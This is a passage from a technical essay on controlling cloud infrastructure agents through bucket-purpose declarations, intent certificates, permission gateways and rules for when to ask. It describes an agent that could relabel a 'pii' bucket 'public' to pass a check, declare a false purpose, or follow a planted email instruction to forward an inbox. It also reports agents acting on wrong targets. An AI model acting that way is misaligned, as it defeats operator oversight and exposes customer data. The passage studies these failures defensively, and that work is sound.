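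Labels also go out of date. Exclusions in Sigma, a shared format for rules that detect attacks in log data, are a related kind of record. Maintainers add an exclusion when a rule raises too many false alarms, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exclusions accumulate and persist. The format doesn't mark which revisions are suppressions, so the study had to compare successive versions of each rule to find them. A declaration that names its author, reason and date would at least be easy to find again.

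An expiry date gives someone a reason to review the declaration. When a declaration expires, the check should treat the bucket as undeclared and report it to its owner. It should not close the bucket automatically, because the company's website could then lose its images if someone missed a reminder. With 40 declarations that each last a year, the owners would together renew fewer than one a week.

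A colleague can still upload a customer list the day after a renewal, so Paranj also proposes periodic content scans to check whether the labels are true. Declarations make these scans less intrusive, because a scanner looking for false "public" labels only has to read the 40 buckets that are already open to anyone on the internet. It needs no access to the company's private data.

If the scanner recognizes a misplaced customer file nine times out of ten, it has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of finding both false labels in the example. Any scanner would miss some false labels, such as a "public" label on pictures of an unannounced product.

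### Buckets with mixed contents

Some buckets don't have one correct label. If analytics-staging holds two customer spreadsheets among its chart images, "public" is right for the charts but wrong for the spreadsheets. Labeling the bucket "pii" would be safer, but the label would then fit only those two files and contradict the rest of the contents.

That contradiction is useful. If the operator requires every bucket to have the label of its most sensitive file, the check fails and somebody has to deal with the spreadsheets. The owner can move them to a private bucket and declare the remaining contents public, so that each bucket's label describes everything in it.

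Splitting a bucket can be awkward when other programs depend on the files' addresses. In that case, the operator can declare a purpose for each folder, since a bucket policy can grant access to some files and not others. The collector would have to work out effective access for each folder, and every upload to the wrong folder would be a new mistake. A label such as "mixed" would be simpler but wouldn't help, because it implies no constraint on public access.

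### An agent that can edit its own label

Suppose an agent tries to make the customer-exports bucket public, and the pipeline rejects the change because the bucket is labeled "pii". The agent can pass the check by keeping the bucket private or by changing the label to "public". If its instructions are to get the deployment working, changing the label may look like the smaller edit.

The way the operator phrases the constraint affects how easily an agent or an attacker can get around it. Paranj warns that somebody could remove a sensitivity label and then make the bucket public. This would get around a rule that starts from the label, such as "a bucket with the label pii must not be public", but not his other rule, which starts from the bucket's access.

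| State of customer-exports, open to the public | "If labeled pii, must not be public" | "If public, must be labeled public" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label is "pii" | Fails | Fails |
| Somebody deleted the label | Passes | Fails |
| Somebody changed the label to "public" | Passes | Passes |

Operators should therefore start from the access where they can. Neither version detects a false label, so the operator also has to control who can write labels. Paranj proposes a second-level rule that lets only members of a named group change security tags. On AWS, an administrator can enforce this with a service control policy that restricts the tagging operations. AWS also has tag policies, but Gilat and colleagues describe these as a way to standardize tag keys and values. A tag policy could reject the value "Public!!" but would accept "public" on the wrong bucket.

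Restricting the agent's credential isn't enough if the labels are in the Terraform files. The agent can edit the label and the bucket policy in one change, and the pipeline then applies both with its own credential, which has permission to write tags. The pipeline can prevent this by checking each change against the label that was in force before the change. The operator can also keep the declarations in a separate file and require the resource owner's approval for every edit.

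An agent can still help by searching the change history and the tickets, proposing a label for the analytics-staging bucket, and listing the evidence for it. If the owner agrees, the record should name the owner as the person who made the declaration. If nobody has answered yet, the bucket should stay undeclared, however good the agent's guess is.

### Declaring against reviewing again and again

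Paranj calls the burden of leaving purposes unrecorded "intent debt". An engineer who accepts a public bucket today will see the same warning next quarter and have to judge it again. Recording the bucket's purpose once is supposed to prevent this repeated review.

Whether declaring each bucket's purpose saves time depends largely on how hard it is to find the owners. Suppose reviewing a bucket from scratch takes ten minutes and the company reviews all 60 every quarter, for a total of 40 hours a year. If a declaration takes half an hour to make and ten minutes a year to renew, the work takes 30 hours in the first year and 10 in each later one, so the company saves time from the first year. If finding each owner takes another hour, the first year takes 90 hours, and the company doesn't save time overall until the third year, when the total reaches 110 hours, compared with 120 for quarterly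 reviews.

The extra hour may be realistic. Gilat and colleagues cite a vendor's survey of 300 IT and security professionals, about half of whom said they spend at least as much time coordinating fixes, including finding owners, as analyzing risk. The researchers are also skeptical of declared ownership, because people fill in the fields by hand and the fields go stale. They prefer to derive owners from the records people leave as they work. That seems right for ownership, since somebody who maintains a bucket leaves such records, but a purpose such as "nothing here is confidential" often leaves none. None of these studies measured how often data-classification labels are wrong, so the 5% in the worked example could be far too low.

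Paranj's comparison also assumes that the scanner keeps no record of earlier reviews. In Access Analyzer, an archived finding stays off the active list, and AWS's *Archive IAM Access Analyzer findings* notes that the user can reverse the decision at any time. A company that archives findings about intended access already avoids most of the repeated reviews, with less work than declaring a purpose for every bucket.

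The case for declarations is stronger when agents do much of the work. An archived finding doesn't help with a bucket that is still closed, because there is no public access to report. The agent assigned to fix the broken images has to check what the bucket is for before opening it, and so does every later agent whose task involves that bucket. The company has to write a declaration once per bucket and renew it, but without one, somebody has to work out the bucket's purpose each time it matters. An operator with little time can start with the buckets that are already public and ask for a declaration before a person or an agent opens another.

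## Limiting each task to what the request justifies

Task authorization is the set of actions that the current request justifies, usually a few operations on named resources. It is narrower than the agent's credential, which has to cover every job the agent does. An agent that looks after a company's storage might review policies on Monday, delete old files on Tuesday and open a bucket on Wednesday, so during Monday's review its credential also lets it delete files and open buckets. A declaration applies to a bucket during every task, so it doesn't specify which of the permitted changes the current request calls for.

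### How far a credential exceeds a task

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) gives a rough measure of the difference. The study uses 600 written tasks at an invented company with six departments. Each task has a label listing which of 15 permissions it needs, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. On the 100 tasks set aside for testing, an agent with all of its department's permissions held about 11 of the 15 on average, while a classifier that read the text of each task granted between two and three. The classifier sometimes granted permissions a task didn't need and sometimes withheld ones it did, but it made too few mistakes to explain the gap.

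Real credentials can be a worse fit. The agent that deleted PocketOS's volume used a token that somebody had created to manage web domains.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, describe a similar mismatch in operating systems. A user may authorize an agent only to summarize a project's results, but the agent's process can often also open network connections and start other programs. Each ability is ordinary on its own, but together they would let an attacker who takes control of the agent copy the project's data elsewhere.

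### From a request to a certificate

Zhu and Wang put a gateway, a server that every tool call must pass through, between the agent and the systems it changes. In their example, a company gives an agent tools for reading, exporting, creating and deleting records, because each has a use in some workflow. A user then asks for a summary of this period's records. The agent's credential allows a bulk export, but the request doesn't justify one. The gateway uses four steps to limit the agent to what the request justifies.

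1. It turns the request into an intent certificate, a short-lived record of the kinds of action, the resources and the effects that the request covers. Only the user's own authenticated message can add anything to it.
2. It removes every tool that the certificate doesn't cover from the list the agent sees. For the summary, the export and delete tools disappear.
3. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway compares the tool, the named resources, the amount of data and the expected effect with the certificate.
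4. It executes the call, refuses it, asks the user to clarify, or holds it for review. A held call may become a draft, which changes nothing until somebody approves it.

A call that doesn't match the certificate can't become a draft either. The gateway refuses it or asks the user. It also asks when it has low confidence in its reading of the request.

An agent can misuse a tool that it needs, so hiding the others isn't enough. Zhu and Wang gave three language models 54 tasks that each contained an attack. With the full list of tools, the models proposed an unsafe call in 50%, 89% and 93% of the tasks. With the shorter list, the figures were 44%, 59% and 70%. Comparing each proposed call with the certificate stopped all the remaining unsafe calls.

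A certificate is valid only for a particular user and agent, and it expires. Zhu and Wang suggest that it expire after a set time, a set number of messages or a completed change. A request with several stages needs several certificates. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete whichever one they approve, the first certificate allows only reading. The gateway issues the second after the user has approved a record.

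One rule holds throughout:

session authority ≤ static authority

Here ≤ means "no more permissive than". The gateway accepts a call only if the static permissions and the certificate both allow it. A certificate that is mistaken or influenced by an attacker can therefore remove the agent's permissions but cannot add any that the credential lacks.

### A certificate for the broken images

The operator's request to fix the "access denied" images doesn't name a bucket, so the gateway has no resource to write into the certificate. It could issue a read-only certificate first and let the agent trace where the images are stored. But the agent would learn the bucket's name from a tool result, which can't authorize a change, so the operator still has to confirm it. Suppose the operator replies that the bucket is called new-site-images. A suitable certificate might then look like this:

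```
based on:       the operator's request and the reply naming the bucket
valid for:      this operator, this agent, this session
may read:       settings and file names of new-site-images
                the account's Block Public Access settings
                the list of CloudFront distributions
may draft:      a change to the access policy of new-site-images
may not draft:  a change that lets the public read the bucket directly
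furthest step:  draft
expires:        after 30 minutes or one completed draft
```

This adapts Zhu and Wang's format. Their scheme treats any policy change as administration, and the gateway hides administrative tools unless the user explicitly asks for such a change. "Please fix this" is not explicit enough. Operators can add narrower categories, and "draft a change to the access policy" would suit this job.

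| Call the agent proposes | Gateway's response |
| --- | --- |
| Read the policy of new-site-images | Executes it |
| Let one existing CloudFront distribution read the bucket | Saves it as a draft |
| Let anyone read the bucket | Refuses it or asks the operator |
| Switch off the account's public access blocks | Refuses it, because the certificate allows only reading them |
| List the files in customer-exports | Refuses it, because the certificate doesn't include that bucket |
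| Create a new CloudFront distribution | Refuses it, because the certificate allows only reading the list |

The last refusal may be inconvenient, because creating a distribution could be the right fix if the company has no suitable one. The agent would then need a new certificate. The operator can also decide to let anyone read the bucket, but they would have to state this in a message, and the gateway would issue a certificate for that specific change.

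The gateway has to work out what a call would do, and the text of the call isn't always enough. Suppose the certificate also let the agent draft changes to the bucket's own blocking settings. A call that switches those blocks off contains no public grant, but it can make an old one effective again. The gateway would need to read the stored policy and calculate the effective access. Zhu and Wang require it to overestimate uncertain effects, and to refuse or ask when it can't put a limit on the effect.

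### When the certificate misreads the request

The rule about static authority doesn't help if the gateway misreads "fix this" as "let anyone read the bucket", because the operator's credential already allows that. All the later checks will pass, since they compare the agent's calls with the certificate, which contains the mistake.

Zhu and Wang prove that the rule about static authority holds if every call goes through the gateway, even if the certificate is wrong. To prove that the agent stays within the request, they also assume that each part of the certificate is at least as narrow as a correct reading of the request, and that the gateway never underestimates what a call will do. Software can check whether a call fits a certificate, but it can't check whether the certificate fits the request unless somebody supplies the correct reading.

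Their tests suggest that models are better at identifying the kind of action than its limits. Three models each wrote certificates for 55 synthetic requests. They identified the right kind of action in 73% to 85% of cases, but the right resources in only 18% to 58%. An equally imprecise certificate for the broken images might correctly allow a draft access change, but allow it for every bucket in the account.

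Even a certificate that matches the request exactly won't show whether a customer spreadsheet is stored among the images. To catch that, the gateway would also need a standing declaration of what the bucket holds, or someone would have to look at the files.

### Results from the prototype

Zhu and Wang wrote both the synthetic tasks they used to test their prototype and the reference certificates that defined the right answers. The prototype adds certificates to OpenPort, their earlier gateway, which already checks static permissions and holds risky changes as drafts.

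One test, run without a language model, used 102 harmless tasks and 74 hostile or ambiguous ones. With OpenPort alone, all 74 hostile or ambiguous tasks left an unjustified high-risk tool visible or led the gateway to accept an unjustified action. With the reference certificates, none did. This is good evidence that the gateway can enforce a correct certificate. Neither setup executed an unsafe action, so the test couldn't show any improvement on that measure.

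In the other main test, language models wrote the certificates and proposed the calls. Three open-weight models each attempted 34 tasks three times, for a total of 306 trials. Zhu and Wang define "unsafe accepted authority" as the share of hostile or ambiguous trials in which the gateway accepted an action that the request didn't justify, even if the action only saved a draft.

| Model | Unsafe accepted authority | Unsafe actions executed | Harmless trials that reached a draft |
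| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0909 (6 of 66) | 0 | 18 of 36 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.2424 (16 of 66) | 0 | 9 of 36 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.2727 (18 of 66) | 0 | 9 of 36 |

All 40 unsafe cases ended as drafts that nobody executed. In 24 of them, the agent drafted a record for a larger amount than the user asked for, and the certificate didn't limit the amount tightly enough. In the other 16, a misleading tool led the agent to draft what looked like an ordinary new record. A draft does no damage by itself, but somebody has to review it and may approve it by mistake.

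The system didn't complete the task outright in any of the 108 harmless trials, and it got as far as a draft in only 36. In 67 of the others, the model wrote a call that the system couldn't process. Since the system didn't complete any harmless task either, the absence of unsafe executions is weak evidence that certificates prevent them. Zhu and Wang also didn't run these models on OpenPort alone. OpenPort turns risky changes into drafts, and that may account for the whole result.

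They then rescored the recorded trials with stricter checks on amounts and resources. Unsafe drafts fell from 40 to zero, but drafts for harmless tasks also fell, from 36 to 15. They wrote the stricter checks after seeing the failures, so the checks may work less well on new tasks.

Stronger models would probably write fewer malformed calls. It is harder to predict whether they would also state the limits of a request more exactly, because many requests don't contain those limits. An operator can test this easily in what Zhu and Wang call shadow mode, where the gateway writes certificates and records what it would have refused, without refusing anything.

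### Attaching the purpose to the data

Purpose-based access control, an older approach developed largely for databases, grants access according to purpose. As Zhu and Wang describe it, the operator records which purposes each piece of data may and may not serve. Anyone requesting the data must have a declared purpose, which the system checks against the record. The system can also rewrite a query to leave out data that the purpose doesn't justify.

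A company could record that the customer-exports bucket is only for preparing invoices. An agent repairing a website then couldn't read it, even if the agent's certificate mistakenly covered every bucket in the account. The certificate alone wouldn't give this protection, because it comes from the request and contains only what the operator mentioned about the data.

Purpose-based control has the opposite weakness. It depends on the declared purpose being true, and an agent that could choose its own purpose might declare "invoices" to get past an error. If the gateway takes the purpose from the operator's message instead, the agent can't change it. The two methods therefore work well together. Neither fully controls what happens after the agent reads the data, and Zhu and Wang acknowledge that a certificate doesn't prove that later uses are acceptable.

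### Permissions that change during a task

An agent fixing the images may not know which permissions it needs until it starts investigating. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets permissions change during the task. A language model writes an initial policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. A solver then compares the old and new policies, much as Zelkova compares two bucket policies. The system applies the new policy automatically unless it allows a call that the old one didn't, in which case somebody has to approve it.

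In one example, a user asks an agent to do the jobs listed in an email from Alice. The first policy lets the agent search only for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. This requires more tools, so the system asks for approval. After the agent finds the user's Slack name, the system automatically limits posts to that name. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The policy doesn't allow the agent to send email, and adding that permission would require another approval.

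Shi and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and ASB, two collections of tasks with planted instructions. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, and only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo would have needed approval. The main results assume a careless user who approves everything. When a person reviewed the policies properly, the attacks' success rate on AgentDojo fell to zero.

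These results are much better than Zhu and Wang's, but they come from a different kind of test, which measures whether an outsider can divert the agent from a clear and honest request. The tests don't cover unclear requests such as "Please fix this", and Shi and colleagues warn that an ambiguous task can produce a policy that is too broad.

### Granting too much or too little

Noyan's classifier chooses an agent's permissions before the task begins, so a hijacked agent can't influence the choice as long as the task description isn't compromised. Noyan weights each permission by risk and compares the results with an agent that has all 15 permissions. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted total, and adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%.

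The second figure can mislead, because a system that granted no permissions would score 100%. With department limits and the classifier together, 23% of the tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Before running the experiments, Noyan had decided that real use would require fewer than 10% of tasks to lack a needed permission and precision to be at least 0.90. None of the threshold settings tested met both conditions.

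The errors also depend on the choice of model. Noyan's main classifier, a small model trained for this job, granted something unnecessary in 23% of tasks and withheld something necessary in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that saw only six examples, granted something unnecessary in 42% and withheld something necessary in 11%. An operator who mainly fears misuse would prefer the small trained model, while one whose agents have to finish their work unattended might prefer Haiku.

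Noyan argues that a better classifier won't remove much of the remaining error because some permissions are too coarse. Permission to read a database covers both harmless and confidential tables, and it alone accounted for about a third of the weighted excess. Similarly, an agent that needs to give CloudFront access to a bucket must have permission to replace the bucket's policy, which would also let it give everyone access. Zhu and Wang's gateway can distinguish these two changes because it checks the proposed policy as well as the name of the operation.

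Another approach is to train the agent to use less authority. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks, each with defined limits on the authority it justified. On new tasks, the model's rate of exceeding such limits fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. Training makes harmful attempts rarer but doesn't block those that remain, so it is better used with a gateway than in place of one.

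### Fixed procedures instead of interpreted requests

An operator can also set permissions without interpreting requests. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft controls more than 20 agents that help run its cloud network. The rules depend on the agent's role, the tool, the operation, the values in the call and the circumstances. For instance, an agent might be allowed to act only during an active incident and on no more than ten devices. No agent has more access than the person it is working for.

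The agents can't directly change the core platform or the network devices. When an agent flags such a change as necessary, it hands the job to a playbook, a fixed series of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. Malik and colleagues report no unauthorized changes in eight months, though the system blocked 0.3% of legitimate operations.

These figures come from the team that built the system, but they are the only ones here from live infrastructure. A change counts as unauthorized only if the rules forbid it, so running a permitted playbook on the wrong device wouldn't count.

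For the website's images, a playbook could take the name of a bucket, check that public access is blocked, and add a policy for the company's CloudFront distribution. Even an agent that badly misread the request couldn't use this playbook to give the public direct access to a bucket, though it could still choose a bucket that shouldn't be on the website. Playbooks are worth writing for jobs that come up often. For other jobs, an operator needs something like a certificate, or a person to make the change.

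### Two authorized requests that conflict

All of these systems check one request at a time, but two requests can each be justified and still be incompatible. In Li and colleagues' example, agent A has to remove a virtual machine and agent B has to replace it. Each agent could hold a valid certificate for everything it does.

If B destroys the machine first, A's attempt fails because there is nothing to destroy. A keeps trying, B creates the replacement, and A's next attempt destroys it. If A destroys the machine first, B's attempt fails. B sees that the machine is gone and creates a new one, which A's operator didn't want. In both cases the cloud provider rejects a call, but the error message doesn't show that another agent has a different goal.

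Li and colleagues are building CloudWeaver, a system to coordinate such agents. It keeps a shared record of the company's resources, how they depend on each other, and which requests led to their current state. Each agent sees only the part relevant to its work. Before CloudWeaver forwards a call to the provider, it locks the resource the call will change and places weaker locks on whatever contains it. Two agents can then create machines in different networks at the same time, but neither can delete a network while the other is adding a machine to it.

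If an agent's call conflicts with one already in progress, CloudWeaver holds it back and tells the agent which resource is involved and what the other agent is trying to do. Agent A could learn that Agent B is replacing the machine and stop retrying. Li and colleagues use this case to explain the design but don't report testing it.

The paper's one experiment covers six Azure operations across three sessions. Two of the sessions each tried to add a subnet (a smaller network within a larger one) to the same network.

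| Method | Time | Operations completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One operation at a time | 33.03 seconds | 6 of 6 |
| Everything ready at once | 18.33 seconds | 5 of 6 |
| CloudWeaver | 25.55 seconds | 6 of 6 |

Azure rejected one of the simultaneous subnet requests, while CloudWeaver made it wait. The result shows that locks can prevent this kind of collision without slowing everything down. But the network had room for both subnets, so the two requests were compatible and only needed to run one at a time.

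Taking turns doesn't help A and B, because B wants the machine to exist and A doesn't. If CloudWeaver makes B wait until A has finished, B may then create a machine that A's operator wanted gone. If it rejects the later request instead, the outcome depends on which request came first. A's operator may be cutting costs on a machine that nobody uses, or may not know that customers depend on it. The shared record shows what each agent is trying to do, but it would look the same in both cases.

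The operator can write a rule for such cases, such as giving priority to the resource owner's request or stopping both agents until their operators agree. CloudWeaver could probably apply one, since its policy already determines whether a conflicting call waits or fails. But a person has to decide which team's purpose matters more.

Locks also don't prevent conflicts between changes made hours apart. Suppose the web team's agent makes a storage bucket public in the morning so that a site's images load, and the security team's agent closes every public bucket in the afternoon. The first change finished before the second began, so no lock stops the second. The second agent could learn from the history in the shared record why the bucket was public, but not whether the security team meant its instruction to cover the website.

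## Deciding when the agent should ask

An agent can read every declaration and ticket about a storage bucket, stay within its certificate, and still not know whether the public should see the files. It can then open the bucket, which may leak customer data; leave it closed, which may keep a website broken; or ask somebody, which takes that person's time.

### Three expected losses

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for choosing whether a program should act, ask or do nothing. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was intermediate, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment when it was high. Horvitz gave each possible outcome a utility, a number for how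 good it is for the user, and the program chose the option with the highest expected utility. This produces one probability threshold between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting.

The same reasoning works with losses. For a bucket that is currently closed, let

- p be the probability that the responsible people want the files to be public,
- L be the loss if the agent exposes the files wrongly,
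- D be the loss if the agent wrongly leaves the bucket private, and
- q be the cost of a question that somebody answers correctly.

The expected loss is (1 − p)L for opening the bucket, pD for leaving it closed, and q for asking. Opening the bucket therefore has a lower expected loss than asking if p is above 1 − q/L, as does leaving it closed if p is below q/D.

Suppose wrongly exposing a bucket would cost $100,000, wrongly closing one would cost $500, and asking a question would cost $20, or perhaps ten minutes of an engineer's time.

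```
Open without asking:          p above 1 − 20/100,000 = 0.9998
Leave closed without asking:  p below 20/500 = 0.04
Ask:                          anything in between
```

With these values the agent should nearly always ask. Suppose p = 0.88, the value an earlier example gave for buckets with "assets" in their names, although those buckets were already open. The expected loss is then $12,000 for opening the bucket, $440 for leaving it closed, and $20 for asking. Even a question that cost $400 would be worth asking. If nobody is available to answer, the agent should leave the bucket closed, because opening it has the lower expected loss only when p is above L/(L + D), or about 0.995.

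Even five independent clues as strong as the bucket's name would bring p only to 0.99979, just short of the threshold, so the agent would need six. Few buckets have six clues that weren't copied from the same template.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

Now suppose a wrong exposure would cost only $50, perhaps because the bucket is in a test account and holds invented customer records. The threshold for opening it falls to 1 − 20/50, or 0.6. At p = 0.88, opening it has an expected loss of $6, which is less than the $20 cost of asking, so the agent should open it without asking.

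L depends on whether people can reverse the harm. Making an exposed storage bucket private again doesn't undo a leak, but if the provider keeps deleted storage volumes for 48 hours, deleting one by mistake may cause no more than a short outage. Operators can therefore reduce how many questions the agent asks by making mistakes less harmful, for instance with restore periods and separate test accounts. This is often easier than raising an agent's confidence from 0.88 to 0.9998.

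The agent can also lower L by choosing a smaller action. When a program is unsure, Horvitz recommends that it do less, but do it correctly. If LookOut couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it showed the whole week. An infrastructure agent could likewise draft a policy change for somebody to review, or open a single folder after checking every file in it.

If the bucket is already public, any leak continues while the agent waits for an answer. On the earlier evidence, p for analytics-staging was about 0.45, so the expected loss would be $225 for closing it and $55,000 for leaving it open. But if the bucket has been public for seven years, most of that loss may have happened already, and only the extra exposure during the wait counts. Closing first and asking afterwards makes sense when the bucket has just become public and a broken page is easy to repair.

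Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested whether agents take possible damage into account. They built 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting old code branches or removing expired objects from storage, and wrote 32 versions of each request. The versions kept the same environment and correct action, but differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect shared or production systems. The agents ran with confirmation prompts switched off, and a program compared the system before and after each run.

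Signs of wider damage barely reduced how often the agents acted. By Horvitz's reasoning, they should have reduced it a lot, since the size of L moves the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9998. Across five combinations of agent and model, in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, it touched a wrong target, went further than necessary, or both. (The paper's abstract gives the same range for all runs.) Vague targets were the main source of wrong-target actions.

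### Overconfident estimates

The rule works only if p is roughly right. Suppose L is $500, which puts the threshold for opening at 0.96. An agent that counts a copied comment as fresh evidence might estimate p at 0.97 and open the bucket. If p should be 0.88, the expected loss from opening it is $60, three times the cost of asking.

Overconfidence costs far more when L is $100,000. An agent that puts p at 0.9999 expects to lose $10 by opening the bucket. If it is right in only 99 of 100 such cases, it loses $1,000 on average. The operator can't easily detect the problem from past results, either. To be 95% sure that an agent errs less than once in 5,000 cases, they would need about 15,000 similar decisions without an error.

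*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) examines a related decision, where a weaker model passes a task to a stronger one if the expected benefit is high enough. The paper proves a bound that ties the method's success to how well the weaker model's confidence matches its real chance of succeeding. In simulations, the method broke down when the two didn't match. The paper leaves open whether current models' confidence signals are accurate enough.

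For actions with a high L, an operator should therefore set a fixed rule instead of relying on the agent's estimate. LookOut's users could set the two thresholds directly, without putting a value on every outcome. An operator could similarly tell an agent to ask before making any production bucket public, unless a declaration covers the change, and to proceed without asking in test accounts.

### From the rule to a procedure

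In practice, the agent can follow these steps.

1. Read the declarations. If the bucket has the label "pii", the agent should not open it.
2. Look up everything that read-only calls can show, such as file names, change history and existing CloudFront distributions.
3. For each fact still missing, work out what to do under each possible answer. If the action is the same every time, drop the question.
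4. Compare the expected losses, or apply the operator's fixed rule.
5. Ask the person who knows, and meanwhile continue with work that the answer can't affect.
6. If the resource owner confirms the answer, record it as a declaration.

If 5% of "public" labels are wrong, as in the earlier worked example, p is only 0.95 for a bucket with that label, and the agent would still have to ask under the rule. But an owner who mislabeled a bucket will probably repeat the mistake if asked to confirm the label. The agent would do better to look for something that contradicts the label, such as a spreadsheet among the images, and ask about that.

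Step 3 can remove several questions at once. The broken-image example began with seven missing facts. Suppose the agent finds that the company already serves its website through CloudFront. It can then keep the bucket closed and add the images to the existing CloudFront setup. The fix no longer depends on whether company rules forbid public buckets or how long the arrangement has to last. The agent still needs to know what the files are, who the audience is and whether the site has launched. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for code generation, similarly selects questions whose answers would change how the program behaves.

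The agent also needs to know when to stop searching, and *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives a formula for this. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the company's tickets contain the reason for a setting, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding the reason if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one, two and three failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds drops to 21%, 14% and 8%, because each failure makes it more likely that nobody wrote the reason down. The paper also shows that an agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, since the answer can arrive while it works.

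### What to ask and whom

The rule assumes that asking, at a cost of q, gets a correct answer. Suppose people approve one in twenty of the exposures they should refuse. At p = 0.88 and L = $100,000, asking then has an expected loss of at least $620, which is worse than leaving the bucket closed. The wording of the question and who is asked both affect how often people make this mistake.

"May I proceed?" is a poor question because the operator wants the images to load, has no reason to think of customer data, and will probably say yes. The agent then has permission but still doesn't know what the files are. The operator might have said no if the agent had mentioned that.

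"Are these files meant for anyone on the internet?" asks for that fact. A person who knows the files can answer it without understanding bucket policies. Yes and no lead to different actions, and either answer is worth recording. The agent can make the question easier by including what it found:

> The bucket new-site-images holds 212 pictures and one spreadsheet, clients.xlsx. Are all of these files meant for anyone on the internet?

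The operator may not be the right person to ask. If another team put the files there, the operator can explain what the website needs but can't decide whether that team's files may be public.

| Missing fact | Who should know |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the files are meant for the public | The resource owner |
| Whether the site has launched | The operator or the marketing team |
| Whether a company rule allows an exception | The security team |
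| Whether a customer contract restricts the files | Whoever manages that contract |

If the operator replies "yes, they're for the website" about another team's bucket, the agent should treat the reply as evidence and still ask the owner. If it doesn't know who owns the bucket now, it can ask the operator or the engineer who last changed the bucket's policy. If the owner doesn't reply, the agent should keep the bucket closed and tell the operator whose answer it is waiting for.

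In Ji and colleagues' test, changing a resource with a different owner counts as acting on the wrong target, but no experiment here measures whether agents ask the right person. In the experiments where agents get answers, the answers come from one simulated user who has all the missing information.

### Whether agents notice missing information

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the descriptions of 500 real software problems until important details were missing. Agents worked from the full description, the short one, or the short one with a chance to ask questions. Another model played the user and answered from the full description.

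When required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 achieved 89% of the success rate it had with the full description, and Llama 3.1 achieved 54% of its own. Without that requirement, the models almost never asked. A separate test mixed full and short descriptions. When the prompt only allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the short descriptions. When the prompt called questions critical to success, it failed to ask about 18% of the short descriptions and asked needlessly about 3% of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder asked no questions under any of the prompts.

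These models are old, and newer ones have done better in some respects. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) hides three to five facts in each of 300 tasks, 150 of which are database queries and 150 code repairs. An agent usually discovers that a fact is missing only after it has started work. It needs all the facts to complete the task, and it can ask a simulated colleague, who answers only questions that target one of them. The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

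| Model | Queries, all facts given | Queries, had to ask | Repairs, all facts given | Repairs, had to ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |

The drop makes the agents look worse at asking than they are, because an agent fails the whole task if it misses one fact. An agent that asks about each fact with probability 0.6 will get all four facts in a task only 13% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the hidden facts in the database tasks, and GPT-5.4 asked about 23%.

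The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models mostly acted on confident wrong beliefs, which corresponds to a p that is far too high. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A fixed rule that makes the agent stop and ask might help in such cases.

Both studies support having the agent inspect its environment before it asks questions. When Claude Opus 4.6 received only the task description and couldn't inspect the database, it asked about 11% of the hidden facts, compared with 61% when it could. In Ambig-SWE, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked about four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder asked six, including some it could have answered by reading the code, and gained only slightly more information. DeepSeek often asked questions too technical for the user to be expected to answer.

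Agents may also ask too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each on underspecified office tasks, with a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through GPT-5.2's work and halfway through Claude's. By then, an infrastructure agent may already have changed a storage bucket's policy.

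### Unstated limits

Agents seem to ask least about restrictions, the kind of fact that matters most for a public bucket. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed different kinds of information from 48 tasks and tested five models in four agent programs, for a total of 20,160 runs. With complete instructions, the agents finished 77.0% of the runs and broke a restriction in 1.3%. They finished 13.8% when the goal was left out. When the restrictions were left out, they finished 77.5%, and every finished run broke at least one restriction.

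This result is partly due to the design, since the agents couldn't obey a rule that nobody had told them. They could have asked whether there was one but rarely did. An agent soon gets stuck if it doesn't know the goal, but it can finish the job without knowing about a restriction and not notice anything wrong, as it could with the broken images.

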